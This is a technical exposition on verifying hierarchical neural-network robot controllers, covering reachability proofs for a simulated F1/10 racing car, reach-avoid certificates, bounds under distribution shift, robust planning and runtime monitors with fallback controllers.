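The exact set on the right is usually too complicated to compute, so the tools use a larger, simpler set that contains it, such as a box. With this larger set, the tools cannot miss an accident, but they can raise a false alarm if the box touches a wall that no actual path would touch. For a robot that moves continuously, the sets must also cover its motion between decisions.

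### How enclosures widen

Suppose the delivery robot's corridor sub-policy starts with the robot within 10 cm of the centre line, and the robot hits a wall if it is more than 75 cm from that line. Let $x$ be the offset in centimetres. At each step the network outputs a correction $u = -x/2$ and the new offset is $x + u$, so the true offset halves.

A crude tool might bound the correction separately and then add the two intervals. With $x$ between −10 and 10, $u$ is between −5 and 5, so the sum is between −15 and 15. The tool has lost the link between offset and correction. It allows for an offset of +10 with a correction of +5, which the network would never produce. The interval therefore grows by half at every step, although the robot is heading for the centre. Splitting the entry set into ten intervals, each 2 cm wide, and following each one separately reduces the error at first:

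| Step | True offset (cm) | Enclosure from one interval | Enclosure from ten intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±10 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 1 | ±5 | ±15 | ±6 |
| 2 | ±2.5 | ±22.5 | ±4.5 |
| 3 | ±1.3 | ±33.8 | ±4.5 |
| 4 | ±0.6 | ±50.6 | ±5.6 |
| 5 | ±0.3 | ±75.9 | ±7.9 |
| 6 | ±0.2 | ±113.9 | ±11.5 |

The proof fails at step 5 with one interval and at step 11 with ten, and a proof over 100 steps would need more than $10^{16}$ intervals. But after five steps the ten intervals still fit within ±7.9 cm, inside the original ±10 cm. If the subtask ends there and the next can start anywhere within ±10 cm, the next proof can begin with ten fresh intervals. Any number of such subtasks can be chained this way. This works only because the enclosure at the end of one subtask fits inside the entry set of the next, so splitting the task would not help if a sub-policy left the robot no closer to the centre than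 it started.

Better tools bound the correction as a function of the offset, and in this example that bound would be exact. But real networks and vehicles are nonlinear, so some error remains at each step, and later steps can magnify it. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, says these approximation errors make existing verifiers hard to apply to long tasks.

### The racing car as a hybrid automaton

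*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete application of this idea to a hierarchical policy. It uses a simulation model of the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, on tracks built from five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. The car must never touch a wall, and it must keep making progress. Jothimurugan and colleagues later trained sub-policies against an adversary for the same five kinds of segment.

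They model the car and track as a hybrid automaton, which combines a finite set of modes with continuous motion inside each mode. Here a mode is a kind of segment. The continuous state has four components, position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, which change according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\phi, \quad \dot v = -c_a v + c_a c_m (a - c_h).$$

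The throttle $a$ is constant, and the sub-policy sets the steering angle $\phi$ ten times a second. The other symbols are constants of the car, such as its length $\ell$. When the car reaches the end of a segment, the automaton switches at once to a new mode and measures position from the start of the new segment. The car does not move during the switch. The automaton can switch to any of the five modes at the end of any segment, so this one model contains every possible track.

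Each mode $q$ has an entry set $E_q$ and an exit set $F_q$, which Ivanov and colleagues call its pre-region and post-region. As in program verification, being in $E_q$ is the precondition of the subtask and being in $F_q$ is its postcondition. The proof has two parts:

- **Mode safety and progress.** From every state in $E_q$, the car reaches $F_q$ after some finite time, stays safe until then, and does not leave the segment anywhere else first.
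- **Switching safety.** For every state in $F_q$ and every switch that the automaton permits there, the state after the switch is in the entry set of the new mode.

By construction, every initial state of the car lies in some entry set, and every state in an exit set triggers a switch. The theorem then follows by induction. The car starts in an entry set, so it safely reaches an exit set, which puts it in the next entry set, and the process repeats indefinitely.

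The proof covers any sequence of segments because even the almost ten million sequences of ten segments contain only five kinds of segment and 25 ordered pairs. Once each segment is safe by itself and each exit set fits into all five entry sets, longer sequences need no further checks. The result also doesn't weaken as the track gets longer. In the high-level model of Neary and colleagues, a deterministic proof like this one sets every subtask's success probability to 1, so their product is also 1.

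Switching safety takes little computation to check. The switch only shifts and rotates the coordinates, so the check only has to test whether the corners of the exit set land inside the next entry set. Mode safety and progress take more computation. To prove them, Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a verification tool that translates the network into a hybrid automaton. This translation is possible because the smooth function in each neuron, $y = \tanh z$, satisfies the differential equation $dy/dz = 1 - y^2$. A second tool, Flow*, then encloses the motion of the network and car together. These tools can only prove that something bad never happens, so Ivanov and colleagues proved progress by setting a deadline and showing that the car is never still short of the exit set when time runs out.

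Straights need a separate argument because they can have any length above a minimum. Ivanov and colleagues first looked for a set of offsets and headings that the car never leaves. This was hard to find because a car near the edge and pointing slightly outwards briefly leaves the set before steering back. They instead used a set to which the car keeps returning. One proof shows that the car reaches this set from the entry set. Another shows that a car in the set returns to it further along the track after some number of steps, without straying too far in between. Applying the second result repeatedly covers a straight of any length.

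### A mode predictor that may be wrong

In the model, the car receives 21 distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres. It has no map and does not observe its position or speed. The high-level policy, which Ivanov and colleagues call the mode predictor, must use the LiDAR distances to identify the kind of segment the car is in. It consists of six small networks, five of which are exit detectors, one per mode. The current sub-policy runs until its exit detector signals that the segment has ended. The sixth network then identifies the new mode, which determines the next sub-policy.

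The mode predictor cannot avoid some mistakes, because a sharp turn looks exactly like a straight while its corner is out of range. The proof therefore does not assume that the prediction is correct. The mode safety and progress property covers the whole controller, including the mode predictor's behavior and whichever sub-policy it selects. In simulated runs, the predictor sometimes chose the wrong mode far from a turn and then corrected itself. Training makes such recovery more likely because each exit detector also learns to signal an exit when it receives scans from the beginning of another kind of segment.

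Neary and colleagues assume a perfect stopping mechanism, whereas Ivanov and colleagues use an actual detector and prove a result about it. Their proof holds only for scans that match the LiDAR model.

Only two sub-policies needed training, one for each right turn. For left turns, the controller mirrors the scan and reverses the steering, and the 90-degree sub-policy also drives the straights. Each sub-policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons according to the main text, or 32 according to an appendix. Training took about 15 minutes. Ivanov and colleagues also trained single networks to drive one whole track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none completed a lap safely.

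### Finding the entry and exit sets

Choosing these sets by hand is difficult because each one constrains the others. If the exit set of a right turn grows, every entry set may have to grow too, and each sub-policy then has to handle more start states. Ivanov and colleagues automated the search, representing the sets as boxes and using simulated runs as evidence.

The entry box must exclude any start state from which a run crashes. If a run starts inside an entry box and finishes outside the corresponding exit box, the exit box must grow to include the finishing state. The next segment begins at that state, so the next entry box may have to grow too. The algorithm enlarges the boxes as little as possible until they are consistent with all the runs, or until a box would have to include a start state that led to a crash. It then runs new simulations and repeats the process. Simulations can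 miss a bad start state, so the result is only a candidate, which the reachability proof then checks. Ivanov and colleagues needed three or four attempts with different reward functions before the proof succeeded. Repeated attempts do not weaken a proof, though they can bias a statistical estimate upwards.

All five modes ended up with the same entry set. It extends 8 cm from the centre line towards the right-hand wall, on a track 1.5 metres wide. The permitted headings span 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree, and the only permitted speed is 2.4 metres per second. The set extends 24 cm along the track, the distance the car travels in the tenth of a second between decisions. The verified sets were slightly larger, to allow for error in the enclosures.

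The sub-policies may well be safe from a much wider region than this small entry set, because the algorithm looks for the smallest boxes that agree with the simulations. A version of the car that observed its true state had an entry set 30 cm wide. But there is no safety guarantee for a car that starts outside its entry set.

### The cost of the proof

To keep the enclosures tight, Ivanov and colleagues divided the entry set for each turn into 1,000 pieces, each half a centimetre square, and verified each piece separately on an 80-core machine.

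| Observation | Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| LiDAR | 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| LiDAR | 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| LiDAR | 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |
| LiDAR, ignoring the delay between decisions | Each of the four turns | 20 | 2.2 to 3.0 hours |
| LiDAR | Straight | 20, plus one for the repeating step | 0.9 hours, plus 2.4 minutes |
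| True state | 90-degree right | 24 | 4.3 minutes |
| True state | 120-degree right | 24 | 4.8 minutes |

The four turns with LiDAR took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, which is 19 days on the machine if each piece occupied one core. Some pieces took more than 60 hours.

Most of this time was spent modelling the laser scanner and the car's motion, and only about 5% computing the neural networks' outputs. If a ray could hit either of two walls from different states in the same enclosure, the tool has to follow both cases, and each can split again. A sharp turn has more open space for this to happen, and some pieces split into more than 70 branches. When the networks receive the true state instead of laser readings, there are no rays to follow, and the right turns took minutes per piece even though the entry set was wider.

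Accounting for the delay between decisions also made the proof take roughly 175 times as long, because it adds a dimension of uncertainty, 24 cm long, to the entry set. Without the delay, the entry set shrinks from a rectangle to a line across the track, and the total for the four turns falls from 36,500 hours to about 208. Allowing for a range of tyre grip or motor strength would add another dimension of this kind.

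### New tracks, slippery floors and faulty sensors

The proof fully covers one useful kind of distribution shift, in which the car drives on a new track built from the same five segments. The track can be any length and can arrange the segments in any order, including orders that never occurred in training. Its straights can be longer than any in the simulations. However, the segments have fixed shapes, so the proof does not cover a track 1.2 metres wide or a 75-degree bend. It also does not cover two turns placed closer together than the model allows.

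The proof also doesn't cover a slippery floor. In the equations above, the car turns exactly as its front wheels are steered, with no term for sliding. On a wet track, the proof would still be mathematically correct, but its equations would not accurately describe the car's motion.

Small changes in the motor can also put the car outside the entry set found by the algorithm. The speed settles at $c_m(a - c_h) = 0.2 \times (16 - 4) = 2.4$ metres per second. If a worn battery lowered the motor constant $c_m$ by 1%, the car would settle at 2.376 metres per second, which is outside the set. A car that starts from rest is also outside it. Both cars may still be safe, since a slower car may be easier to steer, but that would need a separate proof.

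The LiDAR model returns the exact distance to the nearest wall, or 5 metres if no wall is in range. The model omits noise, missing rays and reflections. If a shiny wall made a distance reading too long, the mode predictor could choose a sub-policy that it never chose in the proof. Trials with the physical car are needed to measure how often its scans differ from the model's. A slower processor can also break the guarantee. With 0.15 seconds between decisions, the car could be 36 cm into a new segment before the controller reacted, but the entry set found by the algorithm extends only 24 cm.

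A shift in one subtask can also void the guarantee for the next. For example, the delivery robot that left the waxed workshop 25 cm off centre would have missed an entry set as narrow as this one. A monitor could check at each hand-over that the state is inside the next entry set, but the racing car does not observe its own position, so it would need another sensor.

### What current tools can verify

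Tools for verifying single decisions are much more mature than tools for verifying whole runs. Marzari and colleagues list more than a dozen verification methods for reinforcement learning policies, and only three of them cover more than one step. Two of these use certificates, which are functions on states whose properties a tool can check, and the third uses temporal logic. Only one of the three gives a guarantee that isn't probabilistic.

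For single decisions, some tools can now map the region of inputs in which a policy chooses an unsafe action, as well as give a yes-or-no answer. Engineers can use the map to decide where to train further or which states to remove from an entry set. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole region. An approximate method called PREMAP covered 91% of it in 13 seconds, and a sampling method covered about the same share in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

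VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares tools for verifying properties of individual networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds a network's outputs layer by layer and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The networks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form. The time limits for a whole set of problems could total at most six hours, which is about the average time for a single piece of the racing car's easiest turn. The comparison is loose because the hardware differs and many of the competition's problems involve checking only whether a small change to one input can change the output.

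Networks in closed-loop verification are far smaller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the 2026 competition for systems in which a neural network controls a physical process. Four tools took part, with 12 benchmark problems. Examples include:

- a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which must avoid a collision for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions;
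- a controller for a simple car, with one layer of 500 neurons, which must reach a target within 10 seconds, also 50 decisions;
- a controller for a cart on a spring, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, which must reach a target within 5 seconds, or 10 decisions.

A single turn of the F1/10 track also takes around 50 decisions, so a track with ten turns is about ten times as long as these problems. The start sets are small here too, with the simple car's headings spanning 0.01 radians. The model also includes a disturbance to the car's acceleration of at most 0.0001 in either direction, so reachability tools can handle uncertain dynamics in principle, but this benchmark tests them with very little uncertainty.

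Marzari and colleagues name the lack of standard benchmarks as an open problem for multi-step verification. That seems slightly harsh for closed-loop control in general, since the competition has now run eight times. It is fairer for reinforcement learning, because not all of the competition's controllers were trained that way. The simple car's controller, for example, learned from model predictive control, a conventional planning method. One benchmark, an aircraft system called VerticalCAS, does resemble a hierarchy. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the advice it gave a second earlier determines which network runs next.

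Network size may not be the main obstacle in these problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier that can either refine its enclosure of the physical process or split the problem by the behaviour of a neuron. On the competition's benchmarks it always refined the enclosure, because most of the error came from the physics. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the simple car's controller were uncertain enough to be candidates for splitting in the first pass. The timings for the racing car agree with this. The benchmarks ran on one workstation with an ordinary graphics card, but separate experiments with image inputs took 120 hours on a data-centre GPU, so rich observations still require a lot of computation.

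Hierarchical policies receive little attention in this work. Marzari and colleagues do not treat them as a category or list them among their open problems, which focus on teams of agents and on recurrent networks, whose decisions depend on a memory of past observations. The active sub-policy is also a kind of memory, but it is easier to verify than a recurrent network's because it takes only a few values and a tool can follow each one separately, as Ivanov and colleagues did. Splitting the task does not remove the difficulty, identified in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), of producing a correct and useful abstraction of the environment.

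Other work has applied composition to neighbouring problems. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses inductive invariants, sets of states that the controller and its environment together can never leave, which avoids having to enclose each step of a long run. In *Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) broke a car-following system into skills with explicit guarantees, such as keeping at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead, and checked them with a theorem prover. This reduced the initial verification effort by more than 53% compared with verifying the undivided system. Their notation can leave quantities open, for instance by allowing any deceleration up to the maximum braking force, so one proof can cover a range of dynamics. However, the skills they verified were explicit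 control programs, whose equations a theorem prover can manipulate directly, not neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

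## Mathematical certificates, and what remains of a guarantee when the dynamics change

The reachability proof for the racing car assumed that the car's motion had no randomness. A certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that a sub-policy succeeds from each entry state, even with random disturbances such as wheels that slip a little differently at every step. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state. The bound can be proved by checking a few inequalities about a single step from each state, without following whole paths.

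### Three conditions on one function

Let $\rho$ be the success probability to prove, and let $\lambda = 1/(1-\rho)$. A continuous function $C$ that is never negative is a reach-avoid certificate for a sub-policy if it meets three conditions, given here as in Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*:

- **Initial condition.** $C(s) \le 1$ for every state $s$ in the entry set.
- **Safety condition.** $C(s) \ge \lambda$ for every unsafe state.
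- **Expected decrease.** There is a margin $m > 0$ such that, from every state outside the exit set with $C(s) < \lambda$, the expected value of $C$ one step later is at most $C(s) - m$.

A bound of 0.99 for the corridor sub-policy requires $\lambda = 100$. The function must then be at most 1 at the doorway and at least 100 at the walls, at the edge of the stairwell and wherever the robot touches a person.

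The argument is similar to one about a gambler who starts with one coin, cannot go into debt and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 coins. For the robot, suppose the run stops as soon as it reaches either the exit set or a state where $C \ge \lambda$, and let $q$ be the probability of the second outcome. The value starts at 1 or less and falls on average until the run stops, so its expected final value is at most 1. This expected value is also at least $q\lambda$, because $C$ is never negative, so $q \le 1/\lambda = 1-\rho$. The run must stop eventually, because the value loses $m$ per step on average and so can last only $1/m$ steps on average. The sub-policy therefore reaches its exit set safely with probability at least $\rho$ from every entry state.

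A process whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale, so these functions are also known as reach-avoid supermartingales. They include no deadline. If $m = 0.01$, the average run lasts at most 100 steps, but that bound alone guarantees only that 99% of runs stop within 10,000 steps. Showing that the delivery robot meets its ten-minute limit would need a separate argument.

### Learning and checking the function

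*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) represents the certificate as a second neural network, because such a function is hard to guess for a neural sub-policy. A learner adjusts the certificate, and the policy if necessary, to reduce violations of the three conditions at a sample of states. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space and returns any states that violate them for the next round of training. The loop ends when every check passes or time runs out. A timeout does not show whether the sub-policy meets the reach-avoid requirement.

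The verifier covers infinitely many states by checking a grid with spacing $\tau$. At each grid point it requires an expected decrease greater than $\tau K$, where

$$K = L_C\,\bigl(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\bigr)$$

and $L_C$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are upper limits on the steepness of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. The extra decrease allows for anything that could change between grid points. With slopes of 5, 1 and 10, $K$ is 60, so a spacing of 0.001 requires a decrease of more than 0.06 at every grid point.

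High success probabilities make this difficult because they require steep certificates. If the nearest wall is half a metre from the entry set, the certificate has to rise from 1 to 100 over that distance for a bound of 0.99, and from 1 to a million for a bound of 0.999999. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) has the network represent the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14 for the latter bound. The paper also computes tighter limits on the slopes, and it verifies single policies at probabilities as high as 0.999999.

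Grid size is another limit, because it grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. A million points give 1,000 per dimension when the state is a position on a floor, but the same resolution for position, heading and speed needs a trillion. Collisions with random outcomes are important for robot arms, but *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) found no earlier reach-avoid certificate that covers them. Existing policies also often cannot be certified at a high probability. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), engineers then retrain and try again, with little guidance on what to improve.

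### Certified sub-policies on a graph

CLAPS, the 2023 method of Žikelić and colleagues, applies certificates to a hierarchy. The designer describes the task in SPECTRL, a language that joins reach-avoid specifications with "then" and "or". CLAPS converts this description into an acyclic graph in which each node is a region of states and each edge is a subtask with its own sub-policy. Each region is both the exit set of the sub-policies that lead into it and the entry set of those that lead out, so every successful hand-over is inside the next entry set.

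The algorithm works through the graph from the start. For each edge, it searches for the highest success probability it can certify and multiplies this by the best bound already found for reaching the edge's first node. It skips any edge whose first node has a bound below the requirement for the whole task, since multiplying by another probability cannot raise the bound.

Žikelić and colleagues derive a stronger guarantee from the same function. If its expected value shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and the robot needs at least $N$ steps to reach danger, the failure probability is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$. In their example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 100$, this raises the guarantee from 0.99 to 0.9987. The example is too favourable because it assumes a slope of at most 5, and a function with that slope cannot rise from 1 to 100 within their test environment, a square with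 sides of 3 units. The function must make this full rise between the entry set and the nearest wall, so $N$ cannot exceed the number of full-size steps between them. With the same $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, a wall half a unit away and steps of 0.1 limit $N$ to 5 and the guarantee to about 0.9905.

The test environment has nine rooms in a three-by-three square, and the agent must get from the bottom-left room to the top-right one without touching a wall. It moves up to 0.1 units per step along each axis, with a small random disturbance. A single policy trained for the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the method could not certify it at any probability. When Žikelić and colleagues divided the task and allowed up to four hours per subtask, they certified nine subtasks, with probability bounds from 0.577 to 0.751. The best complete route used three of them and had a bound of $0.723 \times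 0.615 \times 0.745 \approx 0.33$.

Splitting a task into smaller subtasks did not always improve the bound. The bound for crossing from the bottom-left room to the bottom-right one was 0.577 with a single sub-policy but only $0.751 \times 0.714 \approx 0.536$ with two. Neither bound helped certify the full route, because no subtask leading out of the bottom-right room could be certified.

None of the plotted runs of the composed policy touched a wall, so its true success rate may be far higher than 33%. But the delivery robot's owner needs a proven success rate of 95%, which requires about 98.7% in each of four rooms, and no subtask here came close to that.

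### A small change everywhere

All these bounds apply to the dynamics that the designer wrote down. Suppose the real dynamics differ slightly in every state. A standard measure of this difference is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the designer's and the real distributions of the next state.

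Imagine running the old and new systems side by side from the same state. One can pair their random outcomes so that, as long as both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They then follow identical paths for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The new system can fail where the old one succeeded only if the paths have separated, so

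$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{success}] \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{old}}[\text{success}] - \bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\bigr).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the loss is at most 0.095, and a sub-policy's bound falls from 0.99 to 0.895. For five such sub-policies in sequence, the joint bound falls from 0.951 to about 0.574, or to about 0.860 if the change affects only one of them. The bounds can still be multiplied because each one covers the whole entry set.

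This result can hardly be improved without more information about the change. If a wheel jams and ends the run with probability 0.001 at each step, the success rate of a 0.99 sub-policy drops to about 0.896, almost exactly the bound. The delivery robot, with four sub-policies at 0.99 and 100 steps in each room, would keep its guarantee of 0.95 only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 0.000027.

Total variation works well for rare disruptions but badly for a small, constant drift. Suppose the robot's position after each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a worn wheel adds 1 mm to every step. The total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is then about 0.04 per step, and after 100 steps the bound for a sub-policy certified at 0.99 falls below 0.01. If the motion were deterministic, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless after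 one step.

A certificate can handle drift better because its conditions depend on how far the robot moves. Where the certificate has slope 5 per metre, an extra millimetre of movement raises its expected next value by at most 0.005. If the original expected decrease was 0.01, half of it remains. A sub-policy keeps its full guarantee if its expected decrease is large enough everywhere. Near a wall, where the slope may be 200 per metre, the same millimetre can raise the expected value by 0.2, so the sub-policy must steer away from the wall strongly enough to offset that increase.

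### An unknown change in a known region

Cleaners wax one room, or somebody leaves a crate in it. The engineer knows which room has changed but not how the robot will behave there. Lutz and colleagues ask how much of the old guarantee holds whatever happens in that region, without any retraining. Let $X_?$ be a set containing every state in which the dynamics may have changed. The answer depends only on the old bound and on the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of the certificate in $X_?$:

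$$\tilde\rho = \min\!\left(\rho,\; 1 - \frac{1}{\inf C(X_?)}\right).$$

If the lowest value is below 1, the certificate guarantees nothing.

The proof shows that the new bound is valid. Outside $X_?$, the dynamics and the certificate are unchanged, so the expected decrease still holds, even for steps that might end inside $X_?$. Inside $X_?$, the value is at least $1/(1-\tilde\rho)$, and by the gambler's argument the robot reaches values that high with probability at most $1-\tilde\rho$. The bound therefore holds even if every run that enters the region counts as a failure. To show that no stronger bound follows from the same certificate, Lutz and colleagues consider a change that freezes the robot wherever it enters $X_?$. The expected decrease there is then zero, which the conditions permit only where the value is already at the failure level.

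Their example is a warehouse robot in the same nine-room layout. A sub-policy that takes it from the middle room to the room on the right has a certified success probability of 0.88, so the failure level is about 8.3. An obstacle then appears in the bottom-right room, which the robot has no reason to enter. The certificate's value is as low as about 3.3 in that room, so the guarantee drops to 0.70. The sub-policy may be just as safe as before, but this certificate cannot prove it.

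For a sub-policy that starts in the changed room, the guarantee is zero or does not exist, because the certificate is at most 1 throughout its entry set. To choose another route, the program recalculates the bound for every edge of the task graph, gives each edge the weight $-\log\tilde\rho$, and runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, which finds the route with the largest product of bounds. In the warehouse, the original route went through the bottom-right room and lost its entire guarantee. Without retraining any network, the program found a new route through the left-hand and middle rooms with bounds of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, for a joint guarantee of at least 0.33.

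Lutz and colleagues compared this method with full re-certification on 63 cases, pairing each of nine subtasks with a change in one of seven rooms, and used five random seeds. They trained the sub-policies by reinforcement learning and certified them with the method of Badings and colleagues, restarting training up to ten times if they could not prove a bound of at least 0.5. Re-certification treated the changed room as unsafe, so its guarantee also held for any behaviour there.

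Building a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average. Starting from the old certificate took about a tenth of that time. Applying the formula to the old certificate, unchanged, took around a second and gave better bounds on average than starting from scratch.

The quality of the original certificate mattered more. Lutz and colleagues call a certificate tight if it falls below the failure level only in the rooms that contain the subtask's start and target. Only two of the nine subtasks had tight certificates. For those, the average bound was 0.65 with the formula, 0.64 after retraining from the old certificate and 0.53 after training from scratch. Loose certificates had low values in irrelevant rooms, which retraining could correct, though this had a drawback.

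Complete routes showed the same pattern:

| Method | Changed room next to the target room | Change in another room | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Re-certification from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Re-certification from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

There are two ways into the target room, and the certificate for the last subtask on each was loose. A change next to the target weakened both certificates, so every route was affected. When a choice of routes remained, the formula matched the much slower methods. An engineer can apply the formula first and re-certify only if the remaining bound is too low.

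### Verifying against a set of environments

Instead of repairing a guarantee after a change, a designer can prove it in advance for every environment in a stated set. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition distribution with a set of possible ones. An interval Markov decision process is a common form of it, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The high-level policy then maximises its success under the worst permitted distribution:

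$$V(s) = \max_{c}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,c)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'),$$

where $c$ is a sub-policy and $\mathcal{P}(s,c)$ is the set of distributions that its outcome may have. $V$ is 1 at the goal and 0 after a failure.

For the delivery robot, suppose the loading bay, corridor and office sub-policies each succeed with probability at least 0.99. The workshop is quick to cross when its floor is dry, but the workshop sub-policy succeeds less often when the cleaners wax the floor. The storeroom has a rough floor that wax barely affects.

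| Route | Success rate in the room that differs | Bound for the delivery, best case | Bound for the delivery, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the workshop | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.873 |
| Through the storeroom | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.951 | 0.931 |

A planner that models only the dry floor chooses the workshop route. A robust planner chooses the storeroom route, but its bound of 0.931 is below the required 0.95. The designer therefore learns, before anyone waxes the floor, that neither route meets the requirement on every permitted floor.

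The lower limits can come from a certificate, the total variation bound, or the formula for a changed region. The upper limits do not affect the guarantee in this model, because success always takes the robot forward and failure ends the run. Neary and colleagues' model is therefore already an interval model with upper limits of 1. The guarantee covers a shift only if the designer made the intervals wide enough to include it.

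Intervals can also be too pessimistic, because they allow every bad case to happen at once. Suppose wax would reduce the success rate to 0.90 in either room, but the cleaners wax only one room each night. The interval model gives a bound of 0.873 for either route. If the model instead has two separate environments, one for each waxed room, a high-level policy that takes the workshop 47% of the time and the storeroom otherwise has a bound of 0.914 whichever room is waxed, even if the robot cannot tell which.

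Lutz and colleagues object that robust methods require the designer either to know all possible changes in advance or to update the model and solve it again. Their own method needs less information, but it still needs the location of the change.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Each of these methods must be given the size of the change, its location, or the set of possible environments, and cannot produce that input itself. This is a serious limitation, because the shifts that nobody anticipated are often the dangerous ones. Measurement helps only partly. Showing with 95% confidence that a wheel jams less than once in 1,000 steps takes about 3,000 steps without a jam, and the result covers only the kinds of floor the robot crossed. A tilted camera is harder to localise because it can change the robot's actions in every room. The changed region is then the whole building,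 including the entry sets, and the formula gives no guarantee. Statistical guarantees over many tasks have the same limitation. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies a fixed policy on new tasks from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and leaves a measured distribution shift to future work.

Runtime checks solve part of the problem. A monitor at the corridor door can test whether the robot is inside the corridor's entry set, even if nobody knows what might have put it outside. If the waxed workshop floor leaves the robot 25 centimetres off centre, the monitor detects the offset and a fallback controller can stop the robot and centre it. This restores the condition that the corridor's bound depends on, but it doesn't help if the corridor's own floor has changed.

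The gains from checking and repairing hand-overs can be large. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested 64 ordered pairs of manipulation skills, using a frozen network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The average success rate was 98.0% for skills in isolation and 14.2% when the second skill started directly after the first. Returning the arm to its home position between the two skills raised the second rate to 82.8%. In one pair the second skill still failed all ten times, because the arm kept hitting a drawer that the first skill had left open. The paper gives the high-level program two tools written in ordinary code, one to check the next skill's physical precondition and another to clear whatever is in the way. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) also proposes testing whether the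 next skill is ready to start, as well as whether the last one succeeded.

The high-level model can include a repaired hand-over as one more sub-policy. Suppose that, after a shift, up to 30% of arrivals at the corridor are outside its entry set, the monitor catches at least 95% of these, and the fallback then succeeds at least 98% of the time. If the monitor never rejects an arrival inside the entry set, the hand-over succeeds with probability at least $0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.95 \times 0.98 \approx 0.979$, and the delivery bound must be multiplied by this factor. All three figures would need evidence from the changed environment.

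Detection is the weakest of these links when the entry set has no explicit description. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) trains a separate detector for each skill to flag states unlike that skill's training data, so that a planner can reject sequences that rely on those states. Other signals are less dependable. When policies stalled after a hand-over, *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) found that only estimated task progress moved in the right direction, and that a learned world model gave no benefit as a monitor. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) cautions that a monitor for real use needs measured false-alarm and miss rates and must raise the alarm early enough to act, in addition to ranking risky runs above safe ones.

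Distribution shift can also affect alarm thresholds. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) sets the threshold for a non-hierarchical power-network controller so that the fallback covers a chosen share of the critical states in a calibration set. The fallback can be relied on to cover that share only while operation resembles the calibration data.

The fallback needs its own proof. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is at risk. The driving framework extends this to high-level commands, checking whether a command would still let the vehicle pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For the delivery robot, such a check could reject the storeroom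 route before the robot commits to it.

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain how a certificate for deterministic dynamics can provide both the monitor and the information for a fallback. The system stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a region where the fallback can keep it safe and the monitor blocks every action that would take it out of that region. But the monitor predicts the effect of an action using the same dynamics that the proof assumes. If wax doubles the braking distance, a monitor that still assumes the old distance will intervene too late.

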